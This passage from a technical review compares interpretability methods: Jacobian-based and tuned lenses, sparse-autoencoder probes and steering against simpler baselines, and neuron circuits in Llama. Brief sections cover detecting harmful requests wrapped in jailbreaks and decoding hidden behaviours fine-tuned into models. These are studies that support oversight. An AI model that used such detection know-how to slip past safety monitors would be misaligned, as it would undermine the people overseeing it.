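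They then assembled six groups of prompts. Each prompt had a known intermediate word that was in neither the input nor the predicted output, and they scored each lens by how high it ranked that word at its best layer. The J-lens did best in all six groups. Its lead over the logit lens was modest for multi-step questions and associations, and larger for multilingual prompts, arithmetic, poetry and misspellings. The tuned lens did worse than both and found almost none of the intermediate words in the association and poetry groups. In those groups the lens had to be read just before a full stop or a line break, so a lens trained to predict the next token was bound to do badly.

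The order was different on next-token prediction. The tuned lens came closest to the model's output at every depth, while the J-lens was further from it than even the logit lens through most of the network. Gurnee and colleagues consider this a feature, since they didn't design the J-lens to anticipate the output.

Their intervention experiments give some reason to agree. On multi-step questions, removing the J-lens direction for the intermediate word changed the output about twice as much as removing the corresponding direction from either of the other lenses. Swapping one intermediate word for another also changed the answer more often with the J-lens. Any test that measures effects on the output somewhat favours the J-lens, because its directions are derived from such effects. But in the swap test the model had to give the answer that followed from the new intermediate word rather than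 the word itself, and a direction that only promotes its own word wouldn't produce that answer.

However, the ranking test counts how often a lens finds the expected word, but not how many unrelated words rank just as high. Barez and colleagues add that the J-lens works mainly with single tokens and only within a certain range of layers. The J-lens also describes only a small part of each activation. When Gurnee and colleagues approximated activations with up to about 25 J-lens directions, the directions accounted for at most 10% of the variance.

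In roughly the first third of the network, the tuned lens's matrix M was close to the identity, and nearly all the difference from the logit lens came from c. Since c is the same for every input, the tuned lens's better predictions in those layers contain no additional information about the activation. They may mostly reflect which tokens are common.

### Why fitting and differentiating give different matrices

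The two approaches can coincide. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, consider a final state f(h) that depends only on the activation h. If h has a Gaussian distribution, then

average Jacobian of f = Cov(f(h), h) Cov(h)⁻¹,

and the right-hand side is the matrix that a least-squares regression would find. A lens fitted by regression and one built from derivatives would then be the same.

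Activations are not Gaussian, though, so the average derivative and the slope of the best linear fit can differ a lot. Suppose f(h) = h², and h is 0 on three quarters of tokens and 4 on the rest. The derivative 2h is 0 or 8, so its average is 2. The best-fitting line passes through (0, 0) and (4, 16), so its slope is 4.

A second difference arises because the final state also depends on the rest of the prompt. Suppose the final score for "red" is 0.2m + q, where m is how strongly the current activation represents Mars and q comes from words elsewhere in the prompt. If q usually equals 2m in the training text, a regression on m gives a slope of 2.2. The regression uses Mars as evidence that "red" is coming, which predicts well and is a simple version of skipping ahead. The derivative holds the rest of the prompt fixed, so it gives 0.2. Yan and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover this case because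 it treats the final state as a function of the one activation.

Both approaches share the limits of a linear map. Yan and colleagues measured the J-lens's errors on Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, and found them largest in early layers, where the most nonlinear computation remains. Similarly, *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) shows that an attention head scores low with or without the tuned lens's trained map if its output points toward the answer only after a later MLP has transformed it.

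Yan and colleagues also tested whether a lens can do well at prediction but poorly at description, or the reverse. They measured prediction by the number of final layers, counting back from the output, at which the lens's top word was the correct next token. For description, they counted the combinations of layer and position at which a known intermediate concept was among the lens's top ten words.

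| Derivatives included in the average | Prediction (layers) | Description (combinations) |
|---|---|---|
| All position pairs (the original J-lens) | 0.94 | 18.7 |
| The 20% of pairs with the strongest effects | 1.00 | 22.1 |
| Only pairs where t′ = t | 1.00 | 17.1 |
| Only pairs where t′ > t | 0.63 | 15.0 |

The second and third versions predict equally well, but the second finds the intermediate concepts more often, so a prediction score can't replace a description score. Leaving out an activation's effect on its own position made both scores worse, so the two aren't simply opposed.

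### The J-lens on GPT-2

An independent replication compared the J-lens with the logit lens on GPT-2 small and medium. It measured how high each lens ranked the model's most likely next token on 60 prompts. The logit lens ranked that token higher at all 11 layers of GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 layers of GPT-2 medium. At the remaining layer, the J-lens was ahead by one rank. In the early layers of GPT-2 small, the J-lens typically ranked the token in the thousands, while the logit lens ranked it between 1 and 43.

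The result held up under several changes. Fitting the J-lens on 150 sequences instead of 30 made little difference. Leaving out the first 32 positions of each sequence, where activations have unusual statistics, improved its average rank in early layers from about 8,300 to about 400, but it was still far behind.

This doesn't contradict Gurnee and colleagues, who found the J-lens worst on the same kind of measure. Their main claim is that it finds intermediate concepts, which the replication didn't test because its prompts had no known intermediates. A proper test would use questions that GPT-2 can answer only through a known intermediate step, but such questions may be hard to find for models this small. GPT-2 is also a favourable case for the logit lens, as Belrose and colleagues had noted.

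The replication's other test is less favorable to the J-lens. At layer 9 of GPT-2 small, the J-lens did worse than the logit lens on each of the next five tokens, by 8 to 9 nats, so it gave the right token at least 3,000 times less probability. It might have been expected to do better on tokens further ahead, since it averages over later positions. The test still doesn't measure how well a lens describes what an activation inclines the model to say across many contexts, because it scores only the tokens that come next in a particular text. But the result counts against any claim that correcting for changes between layers makes a lens better in general.

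Separate experiments on GPT-2 medium traced the problem to a few directions that the average Jacobian amplifies about ten times too strongly, and that favour grammar and punctuation. Replacing J with J + λI improved next-token prediction at every layer, and at layer 12 the corrected lens scored 0.294, compared with 0.275 for the logit lens. Much of this improvement is expected, because as λ grows, λI outweighs J, normalisation removes the overall scale, and the lens turns into the logit lens. Only the small gain over the logit lens suggests that the Jacobian adds something.

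Results on newer models are better for the J-lens but still mixed. A replication on Qwen 3.6 27B reproduced several of the original experiments with a lens fitted on only 25 prompts. Petrowitsch and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B to have hidden behaviours, compared its weights before and after, and used lenses to turn the main directions of change into words. In 10 of 12 settings, the J-lens improved the typical rank across layers of a word naming the behaviour. It seldom helped once they combined the layers, because it also raised the same unrelated words at many layers, and a count of expected words would not include these false positives.

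The J++-lens, a refinement by Ayonrinde and Lindsey, gave better ranks than the logit lens in all 12 settings. It averages the Jacobian separately over eight clusters of activations, then weights the clusters by how well they bring out known intermediate steps in a set of labelled tasks. The improvement therefore comes partly from fitting, which makes the J++-lens hard to classify as either trained or untrained.

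How much a J-lens adds can also depend on the model. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) shows that in one model that repeatedly reuses the same layers, the logit lens already weakly detects the right word, and the J-lens only makes it more prominent.

### What training contributes on current models

Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, used a trained lens on six Llama, Gemma and Mistral models to see whether it would find answers that the logit lens missed. Nadaf measured how often a lens's top ten tokens included the correct answer to a simple task, such as naming a country's capital. For both Llama models and both Mistral models, this rate was slightly lower with the trained lens than with the logit lens. The largest drop was from 5.7% to 4.8%. The rate hardly changed for the two Gemma models.

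The trained lens in this study used a diagonal matrix, so it could rescale coordinates but not mix them, and it couldn't have undone the swap in the earlier example. It was also trained to minimise the squared distance to the final activation instead of the KL divergence. Nadaf suggests that squared error favours the directions with the most variance, which mostly concern syntax and position, over a faint signal about the answer. Consistent with this, readability tended to fall most at the layers that needed the largest corrections. The study gives good reason to be wary of that training objective, but it doesn't show that a standard tuned lens would do as badly.

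Information can also be present in the activations when every lens scores low. On the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, each lens had the right capital in its top ten at most 5.6% of the time at every layer. A small nonlinear network trained on the activations reached 39.6% on countries it hadn't seen, compared with 12.5% for a control network trained on shuffled answers.

Standard tuned lenses become very large on big models, because a full matrix for activations with d coordinates has d² entries. Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale*, therefore learn only a correction to the identity,

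M = I + (α/r)BA,

where A has r rows, B has r columns, and α sets the size of the correction. With d = 4,096 and r = 64, this needs about 3% as many parameters as a full matrix. They used it to train 482 lenses for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, covering attention and MLP outputs as well as the residual stream.

Their experiments on GPT-2 small show that two lenses can predict the model's output about equally well and still disagree on the top word. Averaged over 12 layers, a full-matrix lens had a KL divergence of 0.543 from the model's output, and a lens with r = 384, which has about the same number of parameters, had 0.539. But the two lenses agreed on the top word only 79% of the time. With r = 64, the divergence was 0.600 and the agreement was 70%. Some disagreements may be near-ties between two words. Even so, a researcher who reads only the top word could describe about one activation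 in five differently depending on whether they had trained the full-matrix lens or the r = 384 lens.

The seed also has some effect. Across three seeds, the full-matrix lens's divergence at the last layer ranged from 0.039 to 0.049. The normalisation step makes the loss non-convex, unlike a linear probe's, so different runs could in principle settle on different solutions. But Pettyjohn and colleagues stopped training after 1,000 steps, so incomplete convergence could also explain the spread.

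### How much text a lens needs

The logit lens needs no fitting data, and the J-lens needs little. Gurnee and colleagues fitted theirs on 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens, but with only 10 sequences (1,280 tokens) it already beat the logit lens and the tuned lens at finding intermediate words. This is probably because each position gives the J-lens an entire matrix of derivatives, but gives a tuned lens only one set of output probabilities.

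Estimating the average Jacobian takes more text at early layers than at later ones. In measurements on GPT-2 medium, the error in the estimate fell in proportion to 1/√n for n prompts, and it was about four times as large at layer 4 as at layer 20. Matching layer 20's accuracy at layer 4 would therefore take about 16 times as many prompts. More text can't remove the error that comes from replacing nonlinear layers with a single matrix.

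A tuned lens has more parameters to estimate. For d = 4,096, each output coordinate of a full matrix has 4,097 parameters, including its entry in c. Nadaf had about 8,200 activations per layer, or roughly two per parameter. That is very little data for fitting a full matrix but plenty for a diagonal one, which has only two parameters per coordinate.

The choice of text seems to matter little for the J-lens. Gurnee and colleagues tried restricting the corpus, leaving out the first tokens of each sequence, and leaving out positions just before punctuation, but none of these changes meaningfully improved the results. The text could matter more for the tuned lens in early layers. If the lens's advantage there comes from c, and c mostly reflects which tokens are common, then a lens trained on code would favour different words from one trained on news articles, whatever the activation.

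A lens also has to match the model it is used on. The public J-lens for one of Google's Gemma models came from the base version, before instruction tuning. For an experiment on the instruction-tuned version, *Silent Dissent* (2026) therefore relies mainly on a new lens fitted on 100 Wikipedia sequences and uses the public one only as a secondary readout.

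## Detecting and steering concepts: learned features against simpler baselines

A lens describes an activation in words, but many people use interpretability methods for narrower tasks, such as flagging harmful requests or making a model write about a chosen topic. These tasks have measurable results, so researchers can compare an SAE directly with a probe, a difference of means or an ordinary instruction in the prompt. The simpler methods have done better in most of these comparisons. Whether the SAE's auxiliary training explains this depends on what information each method had.

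### Labels and training are separate matters

Supervised methods use examples labelled as containing a concept or not, and unsupervised methods don't. Whether a method needs labels is separate from whether it needs auxiliary training. A difference of means needs labels but no training, an SAE needs training but no labels, and PCA and ICA need neither. So when a difference of means outperforms an SAE, the labels may be the reason.

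Researchers can let an SAE use the labels too, by picking the features that best separate the labelled examples. Both methods then have the same information, but a probe can choose any direction, whereas an SAE probe can only select and weight features already in the dictionary. If the best direction is (0.6, 0.8) and the dictionary contains (1, 0) and (0, 1), the closest single feature is (0, 1), which has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with the best direction.

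### SAE probes on 113 datasets

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, trained SAE probes and simpler baselines on the same labels. They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline made the front page or whether an athlete plays basketball, and took the activation at the last token of each text, mainly from Gemma 2 9B. For each SAE probe, they fitted a logistic regression to the 16 or 128 features whose average activation differed most between the two classes. The baselines were a logistic regression on the raw activation and four other standard classifiers.

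They measured success by the AUC, the probability that a classifier gives a random positive example a higher score than a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect classifier gives 1.

Picking the best of many SAE probes after seeing the test results would overstate how well SAE probes perform. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore selected whichever method did best on validation data, and measured whether including SAE probes among the options improved the test result. Adding an option can lower the test score. For example, if a logistic regression scores 0.90 on both validation and test data, and an SAE probe scores 0.91 on validation data but 0.88 on test data, adding the SAE probe would lower the test score by 0.02.

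With up to 1,024 training examples and balanced classes, the practitioner picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test result fell slightly. This was no surprise, because a probe with plenty of clean data hardly needs help from a dictionary. Kantamneni and colleagues then made the problem harder in four ways:

- Scarce data: as few as two training examples.
- Class imbalance: between 5% and 95% positive examples.
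- Label noise: up to half of the training labels flipped at random.
- Shifted data: test texts that differ from the training texts, for example in language.

With scarce or imbalanced data, the SAE probes did not meaningfully improve average performance at any setting, although the practitioner picked them for up to 40 datasets. For the other two problems, validation results are poor predictors of test results, so the researchers compared an SAE probe directly with logistic regression. The SAE probe did worse on average in both.

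An SAE probe can fail when the data distribution shifts. One feature detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUC of 0.99, but its AUC dropped to 0.64 on French translations because it did not respond to the French phrase at all. Someone reading a description such as "mentions of living rooms" would not have known about this limitation.

Bricken and colleagues had reported in 2024 that SAE probes were slightly better than ordinary ones. They had looked at all the tokens in a text and kept each feature's highest strength. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same on 60 of their datasets, the share on which SAE probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. But the competing probes still saw only the last token. The 2024 comparison had instead taken the highest value of each raw coordinate, which is a weak baseline because single coordinates of the residual stream have no special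 meaning. A stronger one learns two vectors, q and v, and computes

score = Σₜ wₜ (xₜ · v), where the weights wₜ are the softmax of xₜ · q over the tokens.

Here q determines which tokens count, and v determines what to look for in them. When this baseline was included, the SAE's share of wins fell to 8.7%. Newer types of SAE did slightly better than older ones, but the trend across eight types was not statistically significant.

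Kantamneni and colleagues concede that even a dictionary of a model's true features might give only a small advantage in probing. Their results are therefore better evidence about how useful SAEs are for probing than about whether SAE features are real.

### Harmful requests in unfamiliar forms

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested SAEs on a practical task, detecting whether a user wants something harmful. They expected a probe built from a few interpretable features to work better on new kinds of prompt than an ordinary probe, because it would be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in the training data.

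They trained on about 4,000 prompts, using activations from the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B. Some of the harmful requests came with jailbreaks, texts designed to get past a model's safeguards. Other prompts looked harmful but were not, such as a request to count the words in a harmful text. The 3,850 unfamiliar test prompts came from different collections and used different jailbreaks and different harmless requests about harmful texts, such as asking for the text in capitals.

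Ordinary linear probes were nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar prompts. A single SAE feature could not fit the training data, but about 20 features could. These features also worked on new prompts of the same kind but did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

Every probe had labels, so missing labels can't explain this result. The restriction to a few features can't fully explain it, because a linear probe trained on the SAE's full reconstruction also did significantly worse on unfamiliar prompts than one trained on the original activations. The SAE had therefore lost information that the task required. Smith and colleagues leave open whether the SAE missed a concept of harmful intent or whether the model has no such concept and the ordinary probe combined many smaller ones.

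The comparison was slightly unfair to the SAE. Its features had revealed formatting differences between the harmful and harmless prompts, such as a tendency to end in brackets, and the researchers removed these differences before the final tests. If they hadn't, the ordinary probes might have learned to rely on them.

### AxBench

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, tested detection and steering on the same concepts. The concepts came from the published descriptions of 500 SAE features at each of four layers, two in Gemma 2 2B and two in Gemma 2 9B. A language model wrote texts that expressed each concept. The supervised methods were trained on 144 examples per concept, half with it and half without. The detection test also included texts that used a related word in a different sense.

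For steering, the model answered ordinary instructions while each method tried to bring in the concept. A language model rated every answer from 0 to 2 on three points: whether it included the concept, whether it followed the instruction, and whether it was fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean,

3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency).

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5, and a zero on any of the three makes the score zero. The table shows averages over the four layers.

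| Method | Fitting | Labelled examples | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | None | No, only the description | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT, a light form of finetuning | Gradient descent | Yes | not tested | 0.741 |
| LoRA, another light form of finetuning | Gradient descent | Yes | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | Gradient descent on one direction | Yes | 0.938 | 0.543 |
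| Difference of means | Two averages | Yes | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE, using the feature behind the description | Gradient descent on a dictionary | No | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, using the feature that best fits the labels | Gradient descent on a dictionary | Only to pick the feature | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| PCA | Covariance matrix | Only to pick the texts | 0.652 | 0.105 |
| Linear probe | Iterative fit | Yes | 0.940 | 0.098 |
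| Word counts | Iterative fit | Yes | 0.914 | not tested |

In detection, the SAE trails the difference of means mostly because the right feature is hard to find. Using labelled examples to pick the feature raised its AUC from 0.695 to 0.917, which closed 90% of the gap. However, a classifier that uses only word counts, not activations, scored 0.914. The language model that wrote the texts probably chose words that made the concepts easy to identify, so this test can't show much about which method best detects concepts from activations.

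Using labels to choose the SAE feature did not improve steering. The feature that detected a concept best was slightly worse at producing it than the feature the concept's description was written for. The linear probe was almost the best detector but steered worse than PCA. Nalagatla and colleagues found a similar mismatch in single coordinates, so a good detection score is weak evidence that a method will steer well.

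The steering results also count against always preferring training-free methods. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced in the same paper, scored more than twice as high as the difference of means. It uses gradient descent to find a direction that both detects the concept and makes the example responses more likely when added to the activations. Training seems to help when it optimises for the task itself, which standard SAE training doesn't do. But even then it doesn't always help, since another vector trained only to make the example responses more likely came last, at 0.026.

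The difference of means beat the SAE on 58.7% of concepts, with ties counting as half. Its win rate was 63% and 64% in the earlier layer of each model, and 55% and 52% in the later one. Neither the SAE nor PCA could contrast texts with and without the concept, and of the two, the SAE did better on both tasks.

Every concept came from a description of one of the SAE's own features, so none should have been missing from its dictionary. This helped the SAE, but automatic descriptions are often wrong or too narrow, which hurt it. The supervised methods learned from texts written to match the description, whereas the SAE's feature was fixed, even if the description did not fit it. Wu and colleagues accept that poor descriptions account for part of the SAE's low scores.

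### Trained and training-free features with the same labels

A difference of means on raw activations has more freedom to fit the labels than an SAE feature does, so comparing the two does not isolate the effect of auxiliary training. A better comparison builds two sets of features without labels, one with auxiliary training and one without, and then uses the same labels to select from each. Liu and Han did this with ICA on two tests from SAEBench (Karvonen et al., 2025).

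The first test, sparse probing, classifies texts with k-sparse probes, which use only k features. Liu and Han let these probes use the positive and negative ends of an ICA component separately. They averaged results over eight datasets and two layers in each of GPT-2 small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B. ICA was competitive with public SAEs and consistently better than PCA and ITDA, which builds its dictionary from stored activations. ICA also beat small Matryoshka SAEs on the one layer where they compared the two.

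In the second test, targeted probe perturbation, the researcher trains a probe for each class, such as each section of a news site, then sets the N features most associated with one class to zero and reruns all the probes. The probe for that class should get much worse while the others hardly change. ICA did better than the SAEs when N was small or moderate, but the SAEs caught up at large N and sometimes overtook it. One reason is that ICA has far fewer features, so removing many of them almost inevitably damages other concepts. GPT-2's 768 ICA components have two ends each, so removing 100 of these 1,536 ends takes away 6.5% of the total, compared with 0.6% for an SAE with 16,384 features.

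A tie in sparse probing is weak evidence that two sets of directions are equally good, because SAEs with frozen random directions also probe fairly well. According to Liu and Han, Chanin's audit of SAEBench's measures, *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), cautions that perturbation scores can depend on the benchmark's settings and should not be used alone, so ICA's advantage at small N is tentative. Even so, neither test suggests that auxiliary training produces much better features for tasks that need only a few of them.

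Another matched comparison concerns the language in which a model answers. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite a 2026 benchmark on Llama 3.1 8B that compared a difference of means computed from raw activations with one computed from SAE features. The raw-activation version scored 84.5 and the SAE version 42.3 on a measure that combines the right language with a relevant answer. Both used labels, so supervision doesn't explain the gap, but their best settings came from different layers, which may account for some of it.

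### Choosing better features for steering

Defenders of SAEs reply that AxBench tested many features unsuited to steering. Some features mainly respond to the input and have little effect on the output. Arad and colleagues (2025) therefore proposed an output score. To compute it, a researcher uses the logit lens to find the words a feature promotes, amplifies the feature, and checks whether those words rise in rank and probability.

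Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, suggest a simpler criterion, the change in the model's confidence when they amplify a feature. In its default form, it is

ΔC = −log p_after + log p_before,

where each p is the probability of the most likely next token at that point. If amplifying a feature raises this probability from 0.5 to 0.8, ΔC is −0.47. They look for features with large changes in either direction, because a feature that leaves the predictions alone can't steer.

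Averaged over three models, steering scores on the AxBench scale were 0.15 without selection, 0.26 with the output score and 0.34 with ΔC. Selecting with ΔC therefore scored about 30% higher than selecting with the output score. The 52.5% improvement reported in the paper is the difference in percentage points between the two methods' gains over no selection. The scores may be somewhat optimistic, because Wang and colleagues tried several groups of features and kept the best one for each SAE.

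In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) replaced the automatic descriptions with topic tags, such as "baseball", that users of 11 Stack Exchange forums had given their own questions. They looked for SAE features that were active mostly in posts with a given tag, left out rare tags and features with a low output score, and kept the 50 best feature-tag pairs. On several forums, these features steered Gemma 2 9B about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, though prompting still did better. In AxBench, LoRA scored about 0.6 on this model and the SAE scored below 0.2.

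When Jørgensen and Hansen sampled 100 features at random and used their published descriptions, the scores were about as low as in AxBench, so the improvement doesn't seem to come from an easier test. The new labels don't fully explain it either, because the selected features steered better than random ones even when both kept their published descriptions.

However, the comparison with LoRA is indirect because LoRA was scored on AxBench's concepts, and popular forum topics may be easier. Prompting also scored higher on the forum topics, which supports this. Jørgensen and Hansen answer that on the concept rating alone, most of the gap between the SAE and prompting disappeared, while the gap between the random features and prompting remained. A direct test would run LoRA and a difference of means on the same forum tags.

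These selection methods also change what is being tested. AxBench starts with a concept and measures how well each method can produce it. Wang and colleagues start with the dictionary and look for features that steer well, and Jørgensen and Hansen keep only the tags that some feature fits. Someone who needs a particular concept may find that none of the selected features matches it. Using thousands of tagged posts to select features also removes much of the SAE's advantage of not needing labels.

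Other recent results in favour of SAEs need the same check on what information the method receives. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe LatDefuse, a 2026 method that edits SAE features to repair answers that irrelevant documents have made wrong. It is given the correct answer and adjusts the features toward it. This shows that editing SAE features can repair an answer, but not that the method could do so without being given the correct one.

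### Whether more interpretable SAEs steer better

Many researchers choose between SAEs by how easily a language model can describe their features. In a study that first appeared in October 2025, Wang and colleagues tested whether SAEs that are more interpretable in this sense also steer better. They trained 90 SAEs (five types at six sparsity levels on three models) and gave each one an interpretability score from SAEBench and a steering score based on AxBench.

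They compared the two rankings with Kendall's rank coefficient. Ignoring ties, this is the share of SAE pairs in the same order in both rankings minus the share in opposite orders. The coefficient was 0.30, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.16 to 0.42, so the more interpretable of two SAEs was also better for steering about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

The relationship was strongest for the sparsest SAEs. The coefficient was 0.54 for SAEs with about 50 active features and −0.22 for those with about 520, although each figure is based on only 15 SAEs and the second is not statistically different from zero. After Wang and colleagues selected features by ΔC, the overall coefficient fell to 0.08, which is also not statistically different from zero.

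Part of the weakness may come from the test. Each SAE steered toward 100 concepts from its own dictionary, so some may have had easier concepts than others. The study also compares whole SAEs, so it can't show whether features with better descriptions steer better within one dictionary. Still, an interpretability score is a poor substitute for a steering test.

### Finding concepts that nobody has named

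Most of the comparisons above start from a list of known targets, so they don't test the strongest argument for using an SAE, which is that it can suggest concepts nobody was looking for.

In a dataset of texts by people and by ChatGPT, Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that separated the two with an AUC of 0.82, but it responded mainly to punctuation, since the ChatGPT texts were more likely to end in a full stop. In a standard dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, another feature often disagreed with the label on sentences that really were ungrammatical. Three language models then judged 1,000 of the sentences, and their majority vote contradicted 25% of the labels.

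Simpler methods could reach the same conclusions. When the researchers ran an ordinary probe for detecting ChatGPT's texts over 2.8 million tokens of general text, it too responded most to punctuation. A probe trained on the faulty grammar labels also picked out mislabelled sentences. But the researchers tried the simpler methods after the SAE had shown them the problem, which made it easier to find. A probe also gives only one direction, which mixes everything that separates the two classes, while an SAE divides the difference into parts that often have published descriptions.

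The SAE also had a limited advantage on the grammar dataset. On the sentences with wrong labels, the single feature was more accurate than a probe with 128 features, which was considerably more accurate than the ordinary probe. A single feature has little room to adapt to wrong labels. But since all three had about the same accuracy overall, the single feature must have been worse on the sentences with correct labels.

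Kantamneni and colleagues also cite a 2024 case in which labelled data were scarce and removing SAE features worked better than the baselines at stopping a model from writing regular expressions, a notation for text patterns. Smith and colleagues consider such successes rather niche, because a regular expression is the kind of simple concept an SAE is likely to capture. They are more hopeful about using SAEs to investigate unexplained failures in a model, and they kept SAEs as a tool for that work although they gave the method a lower priority.

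Discovering concepts doesn't always require auxiliary training, either. Liu and Han's experts found usable labels for 142 of the 150 ICA components they inspected, 127 of them with high confidence. The share was similar in all three models, from 45 of 50 in Qwen to 49 of 50 in GPT-2. Some labels described fairly abstract patterns, such as referring back to one of two alternatives. However, the experts did not label SAE features under the same rules, so the audit can't show which method gives more interpretable results. ICA also finds at most one component per dimension, so it may miss rarer concepts. Liu and Han therefore recommend using it first to help decide where training an SAE is worthwhile.

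## Finding circuits: the model's own neurons against learned features

A researcher looking for a circuit must first choose its components. Recent work has mostly used SAE and transcoder features, because researchers believed that single neurons mix too many concepts to be much use. Arora and colleagues tested that belief, and by late 2026 their result had become part of a wider debate about whether neurons need to be decomposed at all. People in that debate often conflate three claims, even though evidence for one lends little support to the others. The claims are that neurons give small circuits, that people can interpret the neurons, and that superposition is false.

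### Subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B

The main experiment used four versions of a grammatical task, each with a choice between a singular and a plural verb:

- Simple: "The parents" needs *are*, and "The parent" needs *is*.
- Inside a relative clause: "The athlete that the managers" needs *like*, and the same opening with "manager" needs *likes*.
- After a relative clause: "The athlete that the managers like" needs *does*, and with "athletes" it needs *do*.
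- After a prepositional phrase: "The secretaries near the cars" needs *have*, and with "secretary" it needs *has*.

For each version, Arora and colleagues used 300 pairs of openings to choose a circuit and 40 other pairs to test it. They estimated how much each unit affects the logit difference between the two verb forms, averaged the estimates over the 300 pairs, and kept the k units with the highest scores. Then they replaced the activation of every unit outside the circuit with its average over a dataset. If m is the logit difference,

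faithfulness = (m_circuit − m_none) / (m_full − m_none),

where m_none is the value when they ablate everything. Completeness has the same formula, except that they ablate the circuit and keep the rest. Suppose m is 5 for the full model, 1 with everything ablated, 4.6 for the circuit alone and 1.4 for the rest alone. Faithfulness is then 3.6/4, or 0.9, and completeness is 0.4/4, or 0.1. A perfect circuit scores 1 and 0, so despite the name, a low completeness score is the good one.

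Completeness is meant to detect redundancy. If two components carry the same signal and either is enough, a circuit with only one of them has a faithfulness of 1. But its completeness is also 1, because the other component still carries the signal when the circuit is removed.

The same neuron at two token positions counts as two units, so a circuit of 200 units may contain fewer than 200 different neurons. For example, one neuron in layer 19 appears at three positions in a 500-unit circuit for the task with the secretaries.

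### Two changes that closed the gap

Earlier comparisons made neurons look bad partly because they used the coordinates of the MLP's output, after the down-projection, rather than the neurons' activations before it. When Arora and colleagues used those activations, the circuits became about 100 times smaller.

The likely reason is that the neurons form a privileged basis and the output coordinates don't. Each active neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds a multiple of one column of W₂ to the output. That column generally has non-zero entries in all 4,096 coordinates, so describing one neuron's effect can take thousands of output coordinates. The attribution scores fit this explanation. Neurons had more extreme scores than other units, so fewer of them were needed to reach the same total. The important neurons were spread across the model's layers, while the important output coordinates were concentrated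 in the last two.

After this change, SAE features still gave somewhat smaller circuits than neurons when Arora and colleagues used integrated gradients as the attribution method. When they switched to RelP, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. RelP helped SAEs on MLP outputs only slightly, and it did not help SAEs on the residual stream. So the apparent advantage of learned features depended in part on the attribution method.

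SAEs kept an advantage in the comparison under integrated gradients and on Google's Gemma 2 models, where neurons came close to SAE features on the same tasks but did not clearly match them. Enlarging the SAEs for the 2B model from about 16,000 to 65,000 features made little difference to circuit size.

Some details of the set-up favoured the SAEs. An SAE's circuit could include its uninterpretable error term as a single unit, even though that term is a whole vector. When Arora and colleagues chose circuits by comparing each activation with zero instead of using the paired sentences, neurons needed considerably smaller circuits than the alternatives, even under integrated gradients. This matters in practice because a researcher studying an unexpected behaviour may not know what contrasting prompt to use.

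Calling the circuit "small" needs some qualification. The 200 neurons account for the gap between two verb forms, not for everything the model does with the sentence. There are also far more connections than neurons. Starting from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, which have up to 500,000 possible connections per example, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 connections to pass 80% faithfulness. Circuits found with gradients often change when researchers resample the prompts, so the circuit's size is probably more reliable than the list of its members.

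### From Dallas to Austin

To see whether the neurons also made sense, Arora and colleagues used a question that takes two steps to answer, "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" Lindsey and colleagues (2025) had traced this kind of question in another model with a cross-layer transcoder and found features for Texas as an intermediate step. Arora and colleagues used the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and no second model. They kept neurons whose RelP score was at least 0.5% of the sum of the five highest next-token logits, except for 12 that they excluded by hand.

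This left 257 neurons for the Dallas question. The researchers picked 23 of them with particularly meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". The groups match the categories from the transcoder study. Scaling a group's activations up or down changed the model's top answer for every group except "state", and the changes made sense. For example, suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name another state's capital.

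On most of a set of 50 such questions, adjusting the activation of just one neuron in the "say a capital" group could switch the model's top answer from the capital to the state, for example from "Austin" to "Texas".

This is good evidence that some neurons represent a recognisable step of the reasoning. It can't tell us how many do, because the researchers chose these 23 neurons for being meaningful, and the 23 are only 9% of the circuit. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

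The agreement circuits show how hard it can be to decide whether a neuron is readable. In Llama's MLPs, a neuron's activation is the product of two quantities, so it can be positive or negative, and researchers describe the two signs, or poles, separately. In the secretaries task, the highest-scoring neuron at the subject noun has an automatic description about the token "podem", which is Portuguese for "they can". Arora and colleagues read the texts that activate this neuron and found that its negative pole responds to plural subjects in English, and its positive pole, less cleanly, to what look like plural forms of "to be able to" in Spanish and Portuguese. The automatic description seems unrelated to the task because it covers only one instance of this grammatical pattern. Other descriptions in the same circuit, such as one about production processes in chemistry, are harder to connect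 to agreement.

The forum post *Do we need sparsity afterall?* makes a similar distinction for Gemma 2 2B. It expresses reasonable confidence that dense models contain small sets of neurons that control particular choices, but less confidence that people can interpret those neurons.

### Trained alignments and what they can prove

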